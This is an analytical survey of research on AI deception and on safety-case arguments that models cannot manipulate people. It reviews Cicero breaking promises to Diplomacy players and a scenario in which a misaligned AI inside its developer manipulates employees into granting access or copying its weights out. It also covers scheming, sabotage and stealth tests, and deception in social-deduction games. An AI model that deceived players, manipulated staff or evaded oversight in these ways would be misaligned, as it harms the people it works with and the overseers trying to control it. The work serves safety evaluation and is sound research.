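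Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, taught mental-state concepts to three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. The children began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. A control group that learned about physical concepts was significantly less inclined to lie. Both groups lied more over six days of testing, but the children trained in theory of mind continued to lie more than the control group. General development or practice may explain the increase in both groups, but neither explains the difference between them.

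The same kind of training can also lead children to tell polite lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told a polite lie about a disappointing gift. After four weekly sessions on stories about misunderstanding, persuasion and bluffing, the trained children were more likely than a control group to tell one. The effect had faded six months later.

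Lying takes more than theory of mind. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 young children three times, about four months apart. Inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, predicted how their lying developed, as did understanding that other people want different things and have access to different knowledge. Understanding that someone can hold a false belief did not predict it, although lying seems to require that understanding. Experts who draw a capability graph based on what a task seems to need could likewise misjudge which skills matter.

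These results show that a shared component can contribute causally to a harmful skill, but they are weak evidence about how much it contributes. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found only small associations between theory of mind and lying. Some of the children may also have been able to lie at first but unwilling, in which case the training changed their propensity to lie rather than their ability. Children also learn very differently from language models.

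### Cicero

Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, shows all three relations in a machine. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league.

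Cicero has a planner and a language model. The planner predicts what each player i will do by assuming that the player maximises

U = u(π, π₋) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, the probability of each possible move, and π₋ stands for everyone else's policies. The first term, u, is the player's expected payoff. The policy τ is how a human would typically play in that position after that conversation, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from it. The larger λ is, the more the planner predicts that people will do what players who talk that way usually do, rather than follow their interests. Cicero then chooses its own best move against these predictions. It uses a smaller λ for itself, so the conversation affects its predictions about others more than its own moves. The language model turns the planned moves into messages.

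Cicero's planner predicts other players' moves, and it uses this skill both to cooperate with them and to work against them. In one published example, England offers to withdraw a fleet. Cicero puts the chance of this at 85% and pulls back its own fleet as agreed. An attacker deciding whether to strike would want the same estimate. When Cicero plans a joint attack, its predictions take into account that the target doesn't know about the plan. It also predicts how everyone would respond to each message it might send, and drops messages that would lower its own expected score, partly to avoid revealing its plans to an enemy. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* classes Cicero's hiding of information as a behavior that can emerge without an explicit model of the opponent, which is hard to reconcile with a planner that predicts every player's moves.

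Deliberate lying takes the further skill of choosing a message for the false belief it will create. Meta tried to leave this skill out of Cicero. Cicero bases its messages on the moves it intends to make, and the model that labelled the intentions behind messages in its training data was trained on dialogue judged to be truthful. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the result as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

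Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagree in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. In the game transcripts they examined, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot just have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after the plan with Germany. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. It also explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

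The girlfriend message is the weakest of these examples. It has nothing to do with moves on the board, so it probably came from the language model imitating how people chat. The North Sea promise is harder to dismiss, though it could still be a malfunction. Before filtering, experts judged about 7% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan, and the filter meant to remove such messages caught 65% of them in a small test. England would be deceived either way, but a malfunction would be little evidence of whether Cicero could deceive when deception was useful. A handful of selected transcripts also cannot show how often deception happened.

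In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often Diplomacy players broke commitments and persuaded one another. They ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, and told the people that bots were playing. Before each round of talks, they recorded what every player intended to do. Software then compared messages with moves, flagging a broken commitment when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

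| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments flagged | Share of messages | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it broke its word less often per message than human players did and was about half as good as they were at persuading people. Players still suspected it of lying in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Their suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since they correctly identified only five lies in the 2,276 messages they sent one another.

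The finding on persuasion is more reliable than the one on deception. Only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, and it found about 71% of those that existed. It also checked promises about particular moves, so it could miss a false alliance, the kind of deception that Park and colleagues describe. The comparison between Cicero and humans also depends on the unit. Cicero sends far more messages than people do, but the number of flagged commitments per player per game was similar, at 1.3 for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each human. Cicero may therefore have deceived people, as Park and colleagues claim, without being especially good at it, as Wongkamjan and colleagues claim. On this evidence, Cicero was very good at the skills that cooperation and harm share and only modestly good at the skill specific to harm, yet it still beat most of its opponents.

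Cicero's skill at negotiating and its skill at attacking also look largely separate. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages therefore contribute little to Cicero's results, at least against other copies of itself. Yet its language model and its planner's model of human play both came from the same archive of online games, so a larger archive would probably have improved both. Someone who saw only the scores of successive versions might then conclude that better negotiating had made Cicero a more dangerous opponent. Switching off Cicero's messages helps rule this out, but the same test isn't available for a general-purpose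 language model, which has no separate negotiating module.

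## When does a shared skill defeat the argument?

An indirect inability argument relies on the model lacking a particular skill, so it fails as soon as the model acquires that skill. A direct argument can survive, because a model may have every shared skill that a harmful task needs and still fail at the task. A proposed safety case for manipulation applies both arguments to the same harm, which makes it easy to compare how each weakens as models improve.

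### A safety case for manipulation

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers an AI system that works inside the company that developed it and has goals the company did not intend. Employees can do things the system cannot, such as granting it more access or copying its weights to an outside server, so it has a reason to manipulate them. The paper counts bribes, threats, persuasion and deception, including deception by omission, as manipulation.

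A direct argument would rest on tests of manipulation itself. In the proposed design, a volunteer plays an employee doing a task such as debugging code with the AI's help. Unknown to the volunteer, the AI also has a separate objective that it can reach only if the volunteer takes a particular action, such as revealing a password. The action has to seem at least slightly suspicious, because if people would do it anyway, the test would not measure manipulation. The developer can claim inability if the success rate is low enough, for example if the developer is 99% confident that the rate is below 0.1% on every task. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested models on manipulation in pursuit of a misaligned goal like this.

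An indirect argument would rest on the system lacking one of three skills. With situational awareness, the system would know how the company is organised, who has which permissions and where its weights are. Strategic planning would let it form a plan, adapt when something goes wrong and keep going across separate conversations. Theory of mind would let it predict how a particular employee will react. The developer picks a benchmark and a threshold for each skill, and a score below the threshold supports the claim that attempted manipulation would fail. In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues pointed to weaknesses in all three skills. Frontier models had only basic knowledge of themselves, struggled with long-term plans and often got confused about nested beliefs.

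### What happens as the product improves

The indirect argument's premises are that manipulation requires a certain skill and that the model lacks it. Customers want all three skills, so developers are working to give them to models, which would make the second premise false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that even stealth draws on creativity, structured thinking and planning, which are also useful in a product.

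Models' weaknesses from 2025 have already shrunk. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so a developer could no longer say simply that models cannot carry out long plans. Theory of mind is a less clear case. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested models with questions designed to rule out shortcuts through shallower reasoning. GPT-6 Sol answered 92.0% of the simplest belief questions correctly but only 32.5% of fourth-order ones, which ask what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on.

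The 32.5% is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill it would need for manipulation. Human participants answered only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly, yet people manipulate one another all the time. The human figure may understate what people can do, because it comes from a small pilot with three stories that participants could not reread. Even so, it is hard to believe that manipulation requires a level of nested reasoning that most people lack. A threshold can support an inability argument only if it is below the level that the harm requires, and nobody has established that level.

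Once the model has all three skills, the indirect argument no longer works, but its conclusion may still be true. Someone can know an office well, plan carefully and read people accurately, and still be a poor con artist. Cicero, for example, beat most of its human opponents but was a weaker persuader than they were. The developer can still run the direct tests, and if the model fails them, the direct argument still holds.

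Balesni and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a shared skill does not defeat the argument. A developer wants to use an agent to prepare training data for other models. The agent does well on most tests of whether it can reason about scheming in plain view, so the developer cannot claim scheming inability. It also does well on many tests of sabotage, which suggests a real but unquantified chance of harm. The developer then simulates the actual deployment and instructs the agent to sabotage the data. It succeeds about half the time, whereas the earlier component tests had only shown that sabotage was possible. If the simulation had produced almost no successes, the developer could have argued that the agent was too weak to sabotage the data, even though it could scheme.

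### A plan with four steps

Suppose a manipulation has four steps. The model must understand its situation, make a plan, predict how an employee will react, and get the employee to act. Its chances at these steps are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. If the steps are independent and the model must pass them all, its chance of success is their product:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.108

These rates are far too high for a real safety case, but they make the effects easy to see.

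| Change | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.108 |
| Situational awareness becomes perfect | 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Planning improves to 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.252 |
| The model gets three tries at planning | 0.9 × 0.657 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.237 |
| A shorter plan skips the planning step | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| All three shared skills become perfect | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

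Planning is the bottleneck in the attempt. If a developer improves planning from 0.3 to 0.7 so that the model can manage software projects, the model's chance of manipulating someone more than doubles, even though the developer did no work on manipulation. Perfecting situational awareness, which was already good, would have added about one percentage point to that chance.

The bottom row of the table shows how a direct argument could survive. Even with perfect shared skills, the model succeeds only half the time, because the final step limits it. If its chance at that step were 0.001, the limit in Dassanayake and colleagues' example, improving the other three steps could not raise the total above 0.001. This protection lasts only while the chance at the final step does not change. Getting a person to act probably depends partly on predicting how they will react, so better theory of mind could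 improve the final step as well as the shared skills.

The shorter plan is an example of compensation, in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Dassanayake and colleagues give the same example, noting that a model with sophisticated theory of mind but limited planning might still manipulate people in short interactions. In the table, this model is more likely to succeed with the short plan (0.36) than a much better planner is with the long one (0.252).

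Compensation makes a threshold on a single skill misleading. Suppose the developer wants the chance of a successful manipulation by the long plan to stay below 0.15 and tests only planning. At the current other scores, planning has to stay below about 0.42 (0.15 divided by 0.36), so a score of 0.3 appears safe. If the model then improves at the final step from 0.5 to 0.9, the safe level for planning drops to about 0.23. The planning score is still 0.3, under the old threshold, but the chance of success has risen to 0.194. If the short plan is available, no limit on planning will help.

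Dassanayake and colleagues want thresholds to allow for such trade-offs and to include a buffer for improvements after release, such as new tools or further training. As the example shows, the right buffer for one skill depends on the scores for all the others, so the developer would have to revisit every threshold whenever any skill improved.

### Help from the setting

Other parts of a deployed system can make up for a skill the model lacks. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case point out that a model with no situational awareness may find the relevant facts in its prompt, where someone put them to help it work. Stored memory and badly set permissions can have a similar effect. A developer that tests the model by itself may therefore conclude that a skill is missing when the deployed system effectively has it.

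A setting can also supply planning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many agents that solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in more than a million moves. A single agent that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would have essentially no chance of doing this. But every agent in the system had the strategy in its prompt, so none had to devise one. A puzzle with a known solution is much easier to organise in this way than a campaign against suspicious employees. Still, one agent's failure at a long task doesn't show that a system of such agents would also fail.

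Google DeepMind's safety case requires the model to lack at least one of two skills, situational awareness and stealth. The reviewers want the developer to show that it lacks both, because a model with either skill might do harm without the other. For example, a model that understood its situation but was bad at hiding could try to persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly if staff approved of what it was doing.

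They also question whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody hid the update, which went out through a trusted channel, and the ordinary checks failed. An accident cannot show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose, but this one weakens the claim that stealth is necessary, because the damage occurred without exceptional concealment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a similar safety case for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. It records the objection that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm, and expects to drop the inability part from any future version.

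### When multiplication is wrong

The four-step calculation also depends on assumptions that may not hold in real attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which tests of separate steps can put an upper limit on the chance of success at the whole task. The model must have to pass every step in order, with no alternative route. Its chance of passing each step must also be no higher in use than in testing, whatever happened at earlier steps. A skill shared by several steps can break this last condition. In the worst case, the chance of success at the whole task could be as high as 0.3, the score on the weakest step, instead of 0.108.

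Whether the argument holds also depends heavily on how far a failure sets the model back. If the model can try the planning step three times, its chance of getting through rises from 0.3 to 0.657, which helps it almost as much as becoming a far better planner. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. In those results, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps of a task. The goal is 97.5% confidence that a model would complete the task at most 1% of the time. Counting each try at a single step as one attempt, the results support this for up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress.

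Skill at manipulation could defeat the argument or not, depending on how staff respond to failed attempts. An employee who reports a strange request to the security team may end the whole attempt, but one who only refuses may leave the system no worse off. Developers therefore need to know how staff respond before they can say what a set of failed tests implies.

### Three ways to misread a test

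The four numbers may not accurately measure the skills they are named after, because a score on a harmful task may mostly reflect general ability. One of Google DeepMind's stealth tests measured whether a model could steer a person towards a bad decision without the person noticing, and models managed it 35–56% of the time. The reviewers think this reflects persuasion, or time pressure on the user, more than stealth. A model that wrote and reasoned better could score higher without being any stealthier, so a rising score would not show that a harm-specific skill had grown. Comparing the score with one from a harmless version of the task, in which the model argues for the better decision, would help to separate general ability from harm-specific skill.

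A model can also fail a test because of a weakness unrelated to the skill being tested. The reviewers note that a model could fail Google DeepMind's longest stealth test because it explores badly or makes mistakes on simple tasks. Similarly, nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depend on the model noticing that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so a model that gives up too soon or uses its tools clumsily will fail even if it understands its situation. Customers complain about these faults, and once the developer fixes them, the model may pass the tests without having improved in stealth or situational awareness.

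Finally, developers usually train models not to manipulate people, so a score near zero may reflect a propensity to refuse and be only weak evidence about capability. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

### Why keep indirect arguments?

Dassanayake and colleagues rank indirect arguments below direct ones because an indirect argument must also assume that the list of component skills covers every mechanism the model could use. A direct test doesn't need such a list, because if the model finds a route that nobody thought of, and the test leaves that route open, the model will succeed and the evaluators will find out. They advise developers to use direct arguments where possible and add indirect ones where necessary.

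The best reply in favour of indirect arguments is that direct tests of manipulation are hard to run. They need human participants, and Dassanayake and colleagues doubt that researchers could test blackmail, bribery or coercion on people at all. A benchmark of planning or theory of mind needs no participants, and a computer can run it thousands of times. Showing that a model lacks one component skill can also rule out many harms at once. Balesni and colleagues treat the ability to reason about scheming as a prerequisite for every harm that a scheming model might cause. If a model clearly lacks that ability, the developer does not have to list those harms or test for them one by one.

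Testing the steps can also take far fewer runs. Ruling out a 0.1% success rate with 99% confidence takes 4,603 failed runs at the whole task. But if success requires passing four steps, and the model fails all of them, the developer can test each step separately. Four rates of about 0.178 multiply to 0.001, and it takes only a few failures per step to rule out rates that high. For a single try at a four-step task, the method of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues gives these numbers:

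| Steps that the model always fails in testing | Failed runs needed per step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 1 | 4,603 | 4,603 |

The saving is real only if the assumptions about order, alternative routes and common causes are true, and the tests cannot confirm them. Evaluators also have to start the model at each step from a prepared position, which may differ from the one it would reach by itself.

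The saving in runs also shrinks as the product improves. Once the model acquires a shared skill, the developer has to assume that it will pass the step that needs that skill. When only the harm-specific step is left, the developer needs as many failed runs of that step as it would need of the whole task, and each run needs a human participant if the step is getting a person to act.

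## Do helpful and harmful abilities rise together?

In the four-step manipulation example, a developer could improve a model's planning without making it better at the last step, getting an employee to act. An inability argument that relies on a harm-specific skill depends on real models working somewhat like this. If harmful skills rise whenever useful ones do, each release brings the model closer to the limit even though nobody trained it to do harm. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing scores across many models, and few experiments change one skill in a single model.

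### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure anything besides general ability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to combine the twelve scores into the weighted sum that varied most between models. This sum, each model's capabilities score, captured 71% of the variation in the rescaled scores. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

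| What the test measures | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Hazardous knowledge: biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge: chemistry | 0.81 |
| Hazardous knowledge: cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |

The hazardous-knowledge scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Ren and colleagues count less hazardous knowledge as safer. The table reverses their sign, so a positive number means more capable models have more hazardous knowledge.

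These correlations are about as high as they could reasonably be, because a test of dangerous biology seems to track general ability as closely as the benchmarks used to define it. The capabilities score captures 71% of the variation in the twelve ordinary benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with the score at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. The comparison is rough because the table's figures are rank correlations.

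Tendencies behave differently from knowledge. Abler models recognised moral considerations better but also flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on knowledge tests tend to follow capability while scores on propensity tests often don't, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it. The knowledge results are the relevant ones for an inability argument, and they are discouraging. But these results are limited, because knowing facts about pathogens is only one component of making a weapon, and because the strongest models in the sample were from the generation of Llama 3 70B, which newer models have long overtaken.

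### The general factor

Later work has found the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was still 0.68. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

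Estimates of how much this general factor explains vary widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) estimates that it explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds about half in its own collection. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical human data. The number of factors is also disputed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and another that found two factors.

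The factor may be weakening. In Krakauer's data, its share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. A weaker factor would make useful and harmful skills more likely to occur separately, but the 64% figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend.

### Removing the general factor

An analyst can test whether two skills are linked beyond general ability by predicting each score from general ability and checking whether the leftover differences are correlated. Factor analysis similarly separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025).

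Suppose four models have general scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and each also takes a negotiation test and a manipulation test. On the best-fitting lines, a model's predicted negotiation score is its general score plus 10, and its predicted manipulation score is half its general score.

| Model | General score | Negotiation: actual | Predicted | Left over | Manipulation: actual | Predicted | Left over |
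|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 34 | 30 | +4 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| B | 40 | 46 | 50 | −4 | 23 | 20 | +3 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 70 | −4 | 27 | 30 | −3 |
| D | 80 | 94 | 90 | +4 | 41 | 40 | +1 |

The scores for negotiation and manipulation correlate at 0.97, but the parts of those scores that general ability doesn't predict have a correlation of exactly zero. Multiplying these residuals pair by pair gives −4, −12, +12 and +4, which sum to zero. So if a model negotiates better than its general ability predicts, that doesn't help predict whether it also manipulates better than predicted.

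This is less reassuring than it looks. Model D still scores 41 on manipulation, and it can do the same harm whether or not the general factor explains 40 of those points. Removing the factor can also hide a skill that negotiation and manipulation share. If good theory of mind raises scores on most tests, it becomes part of the general factor, so subtracting that factor removes it from the comparison.

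Ren and colleagues' results leave some room for hazardous knowledge to vary separately from general ability. Squaring their correlations suggests that general ability accounts for between 66% and 77% of the variation in how models rank on hazardous knowledge. Some of the remaining variation is noise. A developer would have to deliberately increase the rest to get a strong model that knows unusually little about pathogens.

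### Why the scores might rise together

AI benchmark scores may rise together without one ability improving another, much as newer cars tend to have both more airbags and better radios. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and that laboratories optimise for benchmarks they know about. Any of these would produce a general factor in the scores even without a general ability. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order.

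Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

The difference matters for a safety case because, in a deep world, training a model to write better software also makes it better at sabotage and manipulation. In a contingent world, a harmful skill that no customer wants might stay low if nobody trains it. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent view in a second, much smaller component of the scores. This component separates models that are good at working as agents but relatively weak at mathematics and vision, most of them versions of Claude, from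 models with the opposite profile. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not automatically make its models as strong at mathematics. The newest model among the extremes was GPT-5, so current models could have a different profile.

This evidence concerns skills that developers were trying to improve. It does not show what happens to a skill that everyone neglects.

### Theory of mind and reading comprehension

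Theory of mind is the shared skill most closely connected to deception. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) measured it alongside reading comprehension in open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The models read short stories and answered questions of increasing difficulty. The easiest questions asked what a character knew, and the next asked about a character's state of mind. The hardest asked what one character thought was in another's mind, including in stories where someone hides an inconvenient truth. Newer models understood the texts better, but their theory of mind did not improve as much.

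The paper also compared models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training improved general comprehension but tended to reduce accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind questions. This comparison is better evidence than one between different companies' models, because it holds constant most of what differs between companies. The result suggests that a useful skill can improve while a skill needed for deception gets worse. But the lower accuracy may not reflect lost ability, because, as Aoshima and Akiyama note, models may decline questions that seem to conflict with a safety policy.

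Stories are also an imperfect test for other reasons. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that a person who reads the label will expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Later research found that many such errors disappear if the story spells out that people can see through the bag. This means the errors came at least partly from gaps in the model's knowledge about bags rather than about minds.

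Newer models have overtaken the ones Aoshima and Akiyama tested. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which a player has to act on a guess about the opponent. GPT-5 did about as well as people in a game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted how deeply it reasoned to each opponent's sophistication and outscored the human participants. Both results are for a 2025 model that is no longer at the frontier.

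Changing the prompt also made a large difference. When the experimenters asked GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff per round rose from 18.5 to 27.8, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human result. Better prediction can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompt raised DeepSeek's payoff from 18.0 to 25.1 although its predictions were no better than chance, and raised Gemini's although its predictions were worse than chance. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may come from being less repetitive.

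A machine version of the experiment that taught three-year-olds about mental states would train a model in theory of mind and then check whether it lied better. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the first step. It uses Avalon, a game in which two of five players are secretly evil, and trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on records of an investigator's reasoning about what each player believed and wanted others to believe. In 25 games not used for training, the best version detected the evil players better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and as well as Claude Opus 5.5. It also did better than the original Qwen3-8B on games between humans.

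A small model can thus match a far stronger one at detecting deception, which is hard to explain if one general ability determines every skill. But the training may also have made the model better at deceiving, since the material includes 37 conversational tactics and an account of what makes a listener suspicious, all of which a liar could use. Comparing the trained and untrained models when each plays the evil side would show whether deception improved along with detection.

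### Deceiving and detecting in games

Games with secret roles let researchers measure deception and detection in the same model. In Among Us, impostors try to kill the crewmates without being found out, while the crew does tasks and votes to eject suspects. Early results suggested that the harmful skill was growing faster. O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a similar murder game and found that the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued better in the discussions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model two chess-style ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models but only about as good as them at detection.

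These ratings depend entirely on who wins, and an impostor can win without fooling anyone. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measured detection and deception separately from winning, over 8,718 games with 21 models. Every player estimated the probability that each other player was an impostor, before each discussion and again just before the vote. A model's detection score reflects how close its estimates were to the truth. Its deception score reflects how much the discussion lowered the crew's suspicion of it when it was the impostor.

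No model lowered suspicion on average. In games where every player was a copy of the same model, the results for five of them were:

| Model | Detection score | Rise in suspicion of the impostor | Games won as impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.112 | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.854 | 0.167 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.836 | 0.156 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.020 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.761 | 0.023 | 60% |

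Across all 21 models, these detection and deception scores correlate at about −0.75. Each impostor faced copies of itself, so a model that detects well also had to deceive a crew that detects well. The correlation therefore does not show that good detectors are bad liars. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the table and the weakest detector, won most often as an impostor because the crews it faced were easy to beat.

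Mirakhor also ran 6,798 of the games between different models, which avoids this problem. A model's win rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with its detection score. Its win rating as an impostor correlated at 0.22 with its deception score and at 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival. Among the open models, larger ones were better at detection but not at deception. The "deception" ratings in the 2025 experiment may therefore have measured skill at killing and staying alive more than skill at lying.

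Mirakhor's deception score is also imperfect, because discussion brings out evidence from witnesses, so suspicion could rise even when the impostor lies well. The game software also rejected statements that put the speaker in a room they had not visited, which seems to rule out the simplest false alibi. The results fit poorly with a steady rise in deception, but they do not show that models were unable to deceive.

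Results from other games vary. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) found across 1,100 games of Among Us that impostors mostly equivocated rather than lied, and that this rarely helped them win. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia and found that an automated detector identified the guilty players less often than in games between people. That could mean GPT-4o lies well, or that all its players write alike. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues argue in *WOLF* that language models deceive convincingly but detect poorly, the reverse of Mirakhor's finding. Tests on small, cheap models in the social deduction game *Carrot-Parsnip* suggest that the better detectors were not necessarily better deceivers. Because these studies define success in different ways, they cannot settle whether deception or detection improves faster.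 They do include several cases in which the two did not improve together, all in models that newer ones have surpassed.

### Is deception inseparable from reasoning?

The 2025 survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* takes the strongest position that reasoning and deception cannot be separated. It compares them to a Möbius strip, which has only one side. It argues that as capability grows, deception becomes so deeply rooted that it is "impossible to remove it without damaging the model's core intelligence". It also predicts that the scope for strategic deception will grow exponentially.

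The best support for the view that helpful and harmful abilities rise together is the survey's list of what deception requires: perceiving the world and oneself, planning, and carrying out the plan. A developer can't prevent deception by removing these skills, because a model without them would be useless. But deception may take more than these shared skills, since Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, had them and was still a mediocre persuader.

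The measurements don't support the strong form of the claim either. Hazardous knowledge rises with general ability, but knowledge is different from deception. Mirakhor found no growth in deception with model size, let alone exponential growth. The survey itself calls for making honesty learnable and verifiable, which would be hopeless if deceptive behaviour were inseparable from intelligence. A more defensible version is that a model with strong shared skills could probably learn to deceive quickly, even if it usually doesn't deceive. To test the strong version, researchers would have to try to train the ability to deceive out of a model and measure what else it lost.

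Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a different objection to the evidence for deception. Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and deny it. An observer who looks only at the outcome would call this deceit, although nothing in the program selects a lie for its effect.

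Shkolnikov lists four mistakes that researchers make about language models for related reasons:

- They treat a model's later report of a secret choice as proof that it had made the choice earlier.
- They treat a false answer as the model's preference when it came from random sampling among possible words.
- They treat a preference for a false answer as deceit without checking that the falsehood brings an advantage.
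- They treat a deceptive strategy as the model's own when the prompt or the training data supplied it.

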